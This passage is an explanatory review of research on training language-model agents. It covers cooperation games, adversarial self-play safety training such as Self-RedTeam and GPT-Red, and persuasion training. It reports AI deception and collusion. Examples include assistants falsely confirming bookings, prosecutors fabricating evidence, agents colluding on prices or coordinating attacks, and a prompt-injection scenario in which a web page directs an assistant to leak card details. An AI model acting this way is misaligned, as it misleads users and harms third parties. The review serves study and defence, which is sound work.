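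In Split No-Comm, the agents earned about 86% of what full cooperation would have earned. Since mutual greed already earns about 65%, they achieved roughly 60% of the possible improvement. An early version of the paper compares their strategy there to a "grim trigger", in which a single greedy act can end cooperation for good. A later version shows a more forgiving agent, which retaliated for two rounds and then cooperated again. The difference would matter in practice because a grim-trigger agent could permanently stop cooperating after a misunderstanding.

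In Trust-and-Split, the researchers also tested a simpler remedy, rewarding each agent for the sum of both payoffs. Agents trained this way reached the highest possible reward with each other, but greedy agents trained by naive MARL took advantage of them when the two were paired. Under the game's rules, an honest sharer paired with a greedy agent gets 25 points a round, while the greedy agent gets at least 52.5.

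Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with the sum-of-payoffs agents and with copies of themselves, but almost always defected against the greedy agents. In one game, an agent's partner asked for all the coins in round 6 despite having the losing hand, and the agent did the same in round 7. The partner asked for nothing in round 8, and the agent asked for nothing in round 9, when it had the losing hand. Retaliating gains an agent only 2.5 points a round but takes 25 from the greedy partner, so it discourages greed.

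Piche and colleagues then trained new agents by naive MARL against fixed Advantage Alignment agents. Agents trained the same way had learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, but these learned to cooperate. Their partners responded to bad behaviour, so training for reward produced good behaviour. This is the main promise of training among other agents.

The fixed agents were the six most cooperative from eight training runs. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs ended with persistently greedy agents, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma became unstable. The researchers found that in the failed runs, the text probabilities computed by the generation software had diverged from those computed by the training software, which led to poor updates and garbled language. If this mismatch caused the failures, better engineering may prevent them. Until then, a developer would have to test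 every trained agent, because one in four might turn out greedy.

### What the method needs to know

Piche and colleagues tested two-player games and name larger groups as future work. Duque and colleagues had tried the method with small networks in a larger game, where agents harvest a common resource. Reciprocity gets harder as a group grows, however. If one of ten agents overfishes a lake and another retaliates by taking more fish, the eight who did nothing wrong suffer too. A group may need some way to target the offender, such as the punishments and votes in the simulated fishery.

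The method also needs both agents' payoffs during training, because it uses the other agent's advantage to calculate the weight. This is easy in self-play, where software scores both sides. It would be much harder for a company whose travel assistant bargains with a real hotel, since the hotel won't reveal what each booking is worth to it. The company could estimate that value, but a wrong estimate might lead the assistant to reward the hotel for the wrong things. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies how an agent that learns only from its own reward can sustain cooperation, resist exploitation and get a defecting partner to cooperate.

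After training, the agent no longer needs the other's payoffs, but it still has to see how the other treated it. In all three games, the software shows each agent what the other did before the next round begins, but a traveller's assistant may never find out that the hotel had a cheaper room. The agents also have to meet again, and many travellers visit a hotel only once. A shared record of how agents have behaved could help with both problems, although someone would have to keep it accurate.

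### One persuasive agent in a group

A company that releases one agent can't retrain everyone else's, but its agent might influence them. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Only Align Once* using the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of 10 rounds, each team's members speak in turn and then vote on whether to play Black (cooperate) or Red (defect). If both teams play Black, each gains 3 points, and if both play Red, each loses 3. If only one plays Red, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by 3 and 5 in two of the rounds and by 10 in the last, which makes a late betrayal tempting.

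The researchers first compared seven models. Kimi-K2 had the highest average joint score, 127 out of a possible 150, and Qwen3-14B had the lowest, 25. They then simulated 10,000 games and had Kimi-K2 write the ideal contribution to the discussions. Kimi-K2 had to consider the scores, answer what teammates had said and argue for the benefit of both teams. A filter kept contributions that supported cooperation on principle, whatever the opponent had done, and removed those that called for retaliation.

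Hsing and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on these contributions by behaviour cloning and put the result, which they call a seed agent, in a team with four unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B. The figures below are for versions of the game that weren't in the training data, such as a trade war:

| Team of five | Rounds in which it cooperated |
|---|---|
| No seed agent | 24.8% |
| One agent trained on unrelated reasoning problems | 41% |
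| One seed agent that could only announce its vote | 38% |
| One seed agent that could argue | 62.2% |
| Five seed agents | 95.6% |

The drop from 62.2% to 38% when the seed agent couldn't argue suggests that its arguments mattered, not just its vote. But one agent trained on unrelated problems also raised the rate to 41%, so perhaps 16 of the 37 points gained did not come from the cooperative dialogue. The effect also varied between versions of the game. In a separate test with five runs of each, one seed agent raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a game about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in the trade war.

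Some of the effect lasted after the seed agent left. In teams with one seed agent, cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% when an unmodified agent replaced it. The agents could still see the previous round's results, so they may have been continuing a successful pattern rather than acting on an argument they had accepted.

Talking to the whole team at once seems important. Hsing and colleagues also tried seed agents in Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents trade food in pairs. Under selfish instructions, a population of only trained agents completed 91.5% of its trades, compared with 21.6% for a population of unmodified agents. But under neutral instructions, unmodified agents completed only 38.2% of the trades among themselves when half the population was trained, compared with 34.8% when none of it was.

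The seed agents also differ from Advantage Alignment agents in that they were trained to keep cooperating after a betrayal. According to the paper's appendix, the opponent in the main experiments defected in every round. Against such an opponent, the seed agent's team lost 6 points in each round it cooperated, instead of the 3 it would have lost by defecting. Cooperating still raised the two teams' combined score in those rounds from −6 to 0, but the defecting team got the whole benefit. However, the joint scores reported for the test in which seed agents couldn't argue are too high for an opponent that always defects, so it isn't clear which opponent the teams faced.

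Neither a company nor its customers would want its travel assistant to behave like this with a hotel that kept cheating. Combining the two methods might produce a better agent, one that argues for cooperation but stops when its partner takes advantage of it, though nobody trained such an agent in these experiments.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

Agents that learn to cooperate with each other can harm people outside the game. Suppose two competing hotels use agents to set their prices. For these agents, cooperating means keeping prices high, and defecting means undercutting the other hotel. Tit-for-tat would keep prices high, because each agent would answer a price cut with another. Travellers would pay more, and the Advantage Alignment formula would not penalize this, since it contains only the two players' advantages. Rewarding the sum of the hotels' payoffs would have the same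 effect. Travellers would be better off with the greedy agents that naive MARL produces, because those agents would undercut each other.

A seed agent can make other agents either more or less cooperative. Hsing and colleagues trained one to argue for defection and put it among unmodified Llama models, whose cooperation rate fell from 62% to 13%. They acknowledge that spreading cooperation isn't necessarily good if the norm that spreads is harmful. Agents can also cooperate where developers tried to prevent it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated to attack another company's systems.

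One possible remedy in the hotel example is to count the travellers as a player and include their losses in the payoffs. The game would then have at least three players, and someone would have to quantify what a fair price is worth to the travellers.

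## Safety training with an attacker and a defender

Safety researchers also train language models in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, unlike the social dilemmas, where both agents could gain by cooperating. An attacker tries to make an assistant misbehave, and the assistant learns from the attempts. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a game of this kind in which one model plays both attacker and assistant.

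### The game and its rewards

The game starts from 26,000 requests in a public dataset, WildJailbreak. Half are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The other half look similar but are harmless, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. A round goes as follows:

1. The model plays the attacker and rewrites a request. It makes a harmful one harder to recognise and a harmless one look suspicious.
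2. The same model plays the defender and answers the new version. The defender also practises on unaltered requests.
3. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. Software turns these labels into rewards, and training updates the one set of parameters that both roles share.

Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. Its reward has two parts, one for giving a harmless answer and one for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1 point, the main cases are:

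| Request | Answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +2 |
| Harmful | Says something safe without refusing | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −2 |
| Harmless | Helps | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 |

The attacker gets the opposite reward, so it also gains by provoking a needless refusal. It earns a small bonus if the judge classifies its version the same way as the original request. The rewards in the second row can penalise good answers. If the judge labelled as harmful the shop owner's question about theft from her register, safe advice on preventing theft would earn the defender 2 points less than a refusal.

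Each role reasons before it writes its message, and neither the other role nor the judge sees this reasoning. If the defender could read the attacker's reasoning, it would learn the purpose of the request and might come to rely on information that no real attacker would give it. Hiding the defender's reasoning probably matters less, because the attacker moves first.

Liu and colleagues compared private reasoning with no reasoning, so their results don't isolate the effect of hiding the reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B refused 47% of harmless requests written to look like attacks when it didn't reason, and 15% when it did. On the largest Qwen model, reasoning made no consistent difference to safety.

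### What the equilibrium argument guarantees

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified game, in which an unsafe answer earns the defender −1, any safe answer earns at least 0, and refusing always counts as safe. If the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible request safely, including requests the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction:

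1. Suppose some request would get an unsafe answer.
2. The attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible reward. At an equilibrium the attacker can't improve, so the defender must already be getting −1.
3. The defender could switch to refusing everything and get at least 0.
4. The defender can therefore improve, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

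"Safe" here means safe according to the judge. The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given request, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. When answers vary, the proof limits only the average reward. If the answers to a request are unsafe half the time, earning −1, and earn +1 the other half, their average reward is 0. An attacker that already keeps the defender's average reward at 0 therefore gains nothing by sending that request.

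In an appendix, Liu and colleagues say the theorem still applies if the rules forbid the defender from refusing harmless requests. But refusing everything would then break the rules, so step 3 needs a different fallback. The defender could refuse only harmful requests, provided it can tell them from harmless ones.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Training makes small changes to one network over about 200 steps, and it may stop before the attacker has found every unsafe request. *DACE* (2026) describes how this can happen. The attacker settles on a few tactics that earn high rewards, and the defender learns to resist those but forgets how to resist others. The result is a "shallow equilibrium" in which the model looks safer than it is. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also reports that joint training tends to narrow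 the range of attacks.

Researchers disagree about whether the game should be zero-sum. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps it zero-sum so that the two sides can't both raise their rewards without the model getting safer. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that the two sides' goals aren't exactly opposed, and trains a separate model for each side. According to *ACEA* (2026), some developers separate the roles to avoid conflicts in training. Liu and colleagues saw signs of such a conflict in Llama-3.1-8B, which refused in about 25% of the samples where it was asked to write an attack, compared with at most 0.11% for the Qwen models.

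### Why a fixed set of attacks leaves gaps

Developers often train an assistant on a fixed collection of harmful requests. Suppose it learns to handle all of them but still gives a harmful answer to one unusual phrasing in a thousand. Ordinary users would rarely use that phrasing, but an attacker can search for it and then use it every time. The attacker deliberately causes distribution shift by choosing situations where the assistant is likely to fail.

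An attacker that learns can find some of these gaps during training. Once the defender resists an attack, that attack stops earning a reward and the attacker has to try another. Like DAgger, this method collects training examples where the current policy is weak, but it uses a judge's score instead of an expert's answer.

An attacker also needs an opponent that changes during training. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender and had GPT-4o sort about 250 of its attacks by tactic. In 86% of them, the attacker placed the request in a detailed context. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks.

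### Harmful answers and needless refusals

The table compares self-play with training only the defender, on a fixed set of requests. The first three columns of figures show how often each model gave a harmful answer to a disguised harmful request. The last three show how often it refused a harmless request that looked like an attack.

| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: defender only | Harmful: self-play | Refusals: before | Refusals: defender only | Refusals: self-play |
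|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 1.6% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety training removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 10.6% | 19.4% |

Self-play produced the fewest harmful answers in every row, but also the most needless refusals, so some of its advantage may come from greater caution. Needless refusals fell slightly for the first four models on a second test, which used 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous.

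The comparison is not entirely fair to defender-only training. The attacker's rewrites gave the self-play models 50% more training examples. Based on the training details, the fixed set also probably contained only plain requests, so a fixed set of disguised ones might have closed part of the gap. The requests in the table come from the same dataset as the training requests. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with defender-only training than with self-play on five of the nine tests of harmful requests, worse on three and equally well on one.

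Self-play alone also made the models worse at conversation. On a general test, the largest Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4o fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues fixed this with behaviour cloning on 30,000 of each original model's own answers, which raised the rate to 38.1%. All the trained models in the table had this extra training. The same Qwen model still got worse at following precise instructions, such as length limits. The share of prompts in which it followed every instruction fell from 80.4% to 74.3%.

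### A second agent that helps

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a helper instead of an opponent. In its method, WaltzRL, a conversation agent writes an answer, and a feedback agent decides whether it is unsafe or a needless refusal. If so, the feedback agent suggests changes and the conversation agent revises the answer once. Both agents start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B.

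A language-model judge labels the answers. An answer gets a score $R$ of 1 if it is safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback agent's reward is

$$R(\text{revised answer}) - R(\text{first answer}).$$

The feedback agent receives +1 when its feedback turns a bad answer into a good one and −1 when it makes a good answer bad, but only if the agent also classified the first answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for the quality of the revised answer, which gives it credit even when the first answer was already good. With that reward, the share of unsafe answers rose from 3.7% to 8.4%.

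The following averages cover three sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones:

| System | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One agent trained by reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Two agents, no training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Two agents, only the feedback agent trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
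| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The filter blocks whole answers, so it reduces harm but increases refusals. WaltzRL reduces both, but training one agent alone achieved nearly all of the improvement in refusals and about 63% of the improvement in safety. The helper mainly made the remaining unsafe answers rarer. It also has to run alongside the conversation agent after deployment, although it stepped in on only 6.7% of ordinary requests.

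WaltzRL trains on a fixed set of requests, and its feedback agent does not invent attacks, so the training can have the same gaps as other training on fixed data. The feedback agent could be combined with an attacker that finds difficult requests for it to help answer better.

### Attacks on agents at a larger scale

By 2026, OpenAI was using self-play to protect agents as well as chat assistants. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, planting instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, a hotel's web page could contain text telling a travel assistant to send the user's card details to a stranger.

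GPT-Red, the attacker, started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. It can usually change only one tool result or a few unprotected files, but it can test draft attacks on the defender before submitting one. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it can't earn it by giving up whenever something looks suspicious.

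In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. This may also reduce the problem seen in Diplomacy, where agents trained by self-play did badly with unfamiliar players.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that, in scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded in attacking GPT-5.1 84% of the time, while human attackers succeeded 13% of the time. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In the same scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against the new model, which also resisted all of the competition's human attacks. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no increase in needless refusals.

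OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they don't show that the problem is solved. On difficult attacks and kinds of task kept out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attempts. The Decoder gives a success rate of 3.8% for stronger attacks. At that rate, someone with 50 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks spread over several turns and on requests for forbidden content, which are the subject of Self-RedTeam.

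### What the judge can recognise

An attacker gets no reward for finding a harm that the judge misses, so the defender gets no practice in avoiding it. If the judge mistakes something harmless for a harm, the attacker is rewarded for provoking it. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the assistant was told not to use certain symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese because the grading program counted Chinese characters as a violation.

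Liu and colleagues tested whether their gains depended on WildGuard by training a model with a newer judge, Qwen3Guard. This model did better than the WildGuard-trained model on eight of eleven measures, equally well on one, and worse on the two measures of needless refusals. Self-play also helped in tests scored by other judges. These results are good evidence that the models hadn't simply learned to exploit WildGuard, but judges built for the same purpose may share blind spots.

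Measured safety also varies a lot between studies. On WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, Liu and colleagues found that the original Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 67.5% of the time, while Zhang and colleagues reported 39.0%. Differences in judges or test settings can therefore change the results as much as some training methods do. TriPlay-RL, a method listed in *ReSI* (2026), adds an evaluator as a third role. An evaluator that learns could keep up with new attacks, but people would still have to check what it labels as harmful.

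Even with a perfect judge, refusing bad requests is a small part of acting well over many steps. Each round of Self-RedTeam ends after one answer. Liu and colleagues also tested the three Qwen models with attacks spread over three turns. After training, the attacks' success rate fell from 88% to 62% for the first model, from 88% to 80% for the second, and from 76% to 66% for the third. The test used 50 harmful goals, so the second model's improvement comes from about four of them.

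GPT-Red's defenders act over many steps, but a travel assistant could ignore every planted instruction, finish the booking and still choose a flight with an eleven-hour stopover that the user wouldn't want. An attacker could look for such failures by inventing ordinary requests that leave some of the user's conditions unstated. The judge would then have to determine what the user wanted, which is much harder than checking whether the assistant sent card details to a stranger.

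## Language models trained to win over audiences

Companies and political campaigns often care more about whether people buy, vote or click than about the harm a judge looks for in safety training, and they can train a model on those choices instead. El and Zou (2025) did this with simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*. Their models became slightly more persuasive, and in most cases they also made more misleading or inflammatory claims. According to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), the title comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch as a name for competition that becomes a race to the bottom.

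### Two ways to learn from a vote

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts asked for persuasive text but also told the models to stay faithful to the source. Training works as follows:

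1. The model writes two messages from the same source text.
2. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, plays 20 different people. Each of them considers the two messages and picks the one they would buy from, vote for or like.
3. The message with more votes wins.
4. The model trains on the result.

The last step has two versions. One is rejection sampling fine-tuning, which discards whichever of the model's own messages lost the audience's vote and uses behaviour cloning to train the model to reproduce the winning one.

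Text feedback also trains the model on the winners, and it teaches the model to write the thoughts audience members had before they chose. If several shoppers liked a pitch because it mentioned a soft material, the model can learn that reason as well as the pitch. El and Zou acknowledge that the model may instead learn GPT-4o-mini's stylistic preferences.

### The headline figures and the rates behind them

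El and Zou summarise their results in three pairs:

| Audience | Success | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Voters | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media users | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The two columns use different units. The success figures are percentage points above 50%, so "6.3% more sales" means shoppers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time. The misbehaviour figures are relative increases, which can be large when the starting rate is small.

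Only the social media figures come from a single trained model, Qwen with text feedback. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection sampling, whose deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback, which gained 5.9 points in sales. In the election figures, the vote gain comes from Llama and both misbehaviour figures come from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points. Combining results from different models doesn't always exaggerate the misbehaviour that accompanied a gain, since disinformation rose by 26.2% in the Llama model that gained 4.9 points in the election task.

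The actual rates are easier to interpret. These are the percentages of messages that a detector flagged, averaged over three runs:

| Misbehaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection sampling | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
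| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Social media: harmful encouragement | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

A commenter on Language Log's post mocked the "spurious precision" of a figure like 188.6%, and the objection is fair. The published rates are multiples of about 0.098 percentage points, which suggests around 1,024 messages per run. If so, the 188.6% rise is from about 17 flagged posts to 49, and the 14.0% rise is from about 23 flagged pitches to 27. The first rise is hard to attribute to chance, but the second could easily be noise.

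Misbehaviour rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, method and type of misbehaviour. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while their disinformation fell by 14.7% with rejection sampling and 28.9% with text feedback. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misbehaviour fell in 7 of the 20 combinations. Across the two audiences, it fell in 6 of 20 cases with rejection sampling and 3 of 20 with text feedback. Misrepresentation and populism rose in every combination with both audiences, so those are the firmest results.

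Misbehaviour also rose where it brought almost no gain. Qwen's sales pitches became 57.1% more likely to misrepresent the product after rejection sampling, but shoppers preferred them only 50.1% of the time.

### How copying winners spreads false claims

In one example, the product description for a watch case didn't specify the material, and neither did the untrained model's pitch. After rejection sampling, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft, flexible silicone. A shopper who reads only the pitch can't tell that the silicone is invented, and may well prefer the more specific version.

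The audience's vote shows which message won but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of training on pairwise preferences, because the training also reinforces any trait that tends to accompany good answers. If a winning pitch is lively but contains a false claim, a model trained to imitate it copies both the style and the claim.

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a fraction $p$ of messages contain a false claim, and such a message beats an honest one with probability $q$. A winner contains a false claim if both messages did, or if only one did and it won, so the fraction among the winners is

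$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q.$$

If $q$ is 50%, the rate doesn't change. If $p$ is 2% and $q$ is 60%, the rate among the winners is 2.4%. If a model reproduced the winners' rate exactly after each round, its rate would reach about 11% after ten rounds, even though the audience only mildly prefers false claims.

This can't be the whole explanation for Qwen's social media posts. Before training, 1.66% of them contained a false claim, so even if every post with a false claim had beaten every honest one, only 3.3% of the winners would have contained one. The trained models' rates were 4.0% and 4.8%. Perhaps the winning posts were more specific, and the models learned to include more figures without learning to copy them correctly. In an example about a bombing in Pakistan, the untrained model gave no death toll, the model trained by rejection sampling gave the correct figure of 78, and the one trained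 with text feedback gave 80.

The prompt always included an instruction to stay faithful to the source, but this didn't prevent any of this behavior. The vote doesn't depend on whether a message follows the instruction. When a message that breaks it wins, training treats that message as a good response to the instruction, which may teach the model to give the instruction less weight.

### Film characters, keyword tests and a small human study

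The 20 people in the main audience came from a dataset of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article from the education company deeplearning.ai, calls using so few model-played characters a significant limitation. Simulated people differ from real ones in other tests, so El and Zou checked their sales results with human shoppers. Thirty-eight people compared 49 pairs of pitches, each with one from a model before training and one from after. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 answers, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers.

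El and Zou treated the 925 answers as independent, but 19 people judged each pair, so the analysis overstates the certainty of the result. If answers about the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise from about 1.6 to 2.7 points, and the preference would still probably be real. The study confirms that the training made pitches more persuasive to people, but it doesn't test whether people prefer pitches with false claims or what a model would learn from human votes. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish a seller who makes things up.

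GPT-4o detected misbehaviour by answering one question about each message, and some of the questions were narrow. "Disinformation" meant any number or statistic that wasn't in the prompt, so a made-up quotation wouldn't count. "Populism" meant charged phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people", which is why the detector flagged a quarter of the campaign statements before any training. GPT-4o judged sales pitches by whether they recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, rather than by whether the pitches themselves were deceptive.

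El and Zou compared each detector with human labels on 20 examples. Four of the five detectors agreed with the labels on 18 of the 20, but the detector for harmful encouragement missed four of ten true cases. Ten harmless examples per detector are too few to measure the rate of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless messages would have a 60% chance of flagging none of the ten, and 5% is higher than any rate in the table for misrepresentation or harmful encouragement. False alarms would affect the results before and after training alike, so they can't easily explain a rise unless training made the messages look more suspicious without making them worse.

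The experiment involves less competition than the title suggests, because each training contest is between two messages by the same model. No rival learns to respond to another's exaggerations, as sellers would in the race to the bottom that El and Zou warn of, so the results don't test their warning. The warning is still plausible, because naive training did make language models greedy when they played social dilemmas against each other.

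### Persuading a jury

A year later, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) independently found a much larger effect, using a better test for fabrication. The experiment uses records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen3 model plays the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model plays a juror. The prosecutor gets a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue for conviction. Its reward is the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Because the list is fixed, a judge can count the prosecutor's claims that have no support in it.

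After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor moved a juror who started at 10% up by an average of 86 points, compared with 49 before training. The 8-billion-parameter prosecutor's average gain rose from 37 to 86 points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also made more things up when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, although their training included only trials.

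Honest persuasion also worked. Wei and colleagues checked which of 42 strategies were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. Misrepresentation, pressing the juror to change their mind, and fabrication had some of the strongest associations, but so did logical argument and anchoring, which they class as acceptable. The reward didn't depend on whether a strategy was acceptable, so training could reinforce whichever strategies were easiest to find.

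Some of the fabrication was error rather than lying, because the prosecutor was losing track of what was in the evidence as well as learning to ignore it. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether particular fabricated claims were true, models from later in training accepted more of them. The models also accepted more when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked outside one.

Other results are mixed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception among language models that bargain over prices. But in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning towards a business goal raised the rate of deception by two percentage points, which wasn't a clear change.

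### Penalties, clean examples and filters

The most direct remedy is to penalize dishonesty. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of unacceptable strategy that a judge found. Suppose an honest argument moves the juror from 10% to 60%, for a reward of 0.50, and a fabricated witness would move them from 10% to 86%. With the penalty, the reward for the fabrication is 0.76 − 0.30 = 0.46, slightly less than for the honest argument.

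When the reward included the penalty and the prompt listed acceptable and unacceptable strategies, the number of unacceptable strategies fell by about 56% for both sizes of model. Persuasion still improved, but only by 26–27%, compared with 76% and 132% when persuasion was the only goal. The penalty worked better on coercive strategies than on distortions of the truth, possibly because it counts each type of strategy only once, so a prosecutor that has invented one witness can invent five more without further penalty. The reward and the evaluation used the same judge, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge fails to detect.

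Filtering the examples before copying them helped less. Wei and colleagues collected trial arguments from GPT-5.4-mini, kept the 614 in which the judge found nothing unacceptable, and trained the prosecutor on them by behaviour cloning. This cut unacceptable strategies by 45% for the smaller model and 16% for the larger, but most of the benefit disappeared soon after reinforcement learning for persuasion began. The model sometimes used strategies that its own written reasoning had identified as forbidden. The filtered examples were more useful as a starting point for training with the penalty, which then led to fewer unacceptable strategies and more persuasion than the penalty alone.

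Training the prosecutor to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at recognising them but barely changed how often it misbehaved.

Filtering can also lead a model to misbehave in ways that the filter doesn't detect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, an assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A variant trained only to copy the best-rated conversations gave similar results in early tests.

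Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings, but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful advice, and the model learned to give those users such advice while treating everyone else properly. An average approval score would hide this behavior, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected it.

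Companies that offer training services can refuse some jobs. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train a model on campaign statements but accepted their training jobs for sales and social media.

Part of the problem is that users of a travel assistant rate the conversation before they know whether they have a ticket. A developer could instead base the reward on the airline's records. This would catch false confirmations, but not an assistant that discourages people from travelling, because there would be no booking to check and the weather in New York is sometimes a good reason to stay at home.
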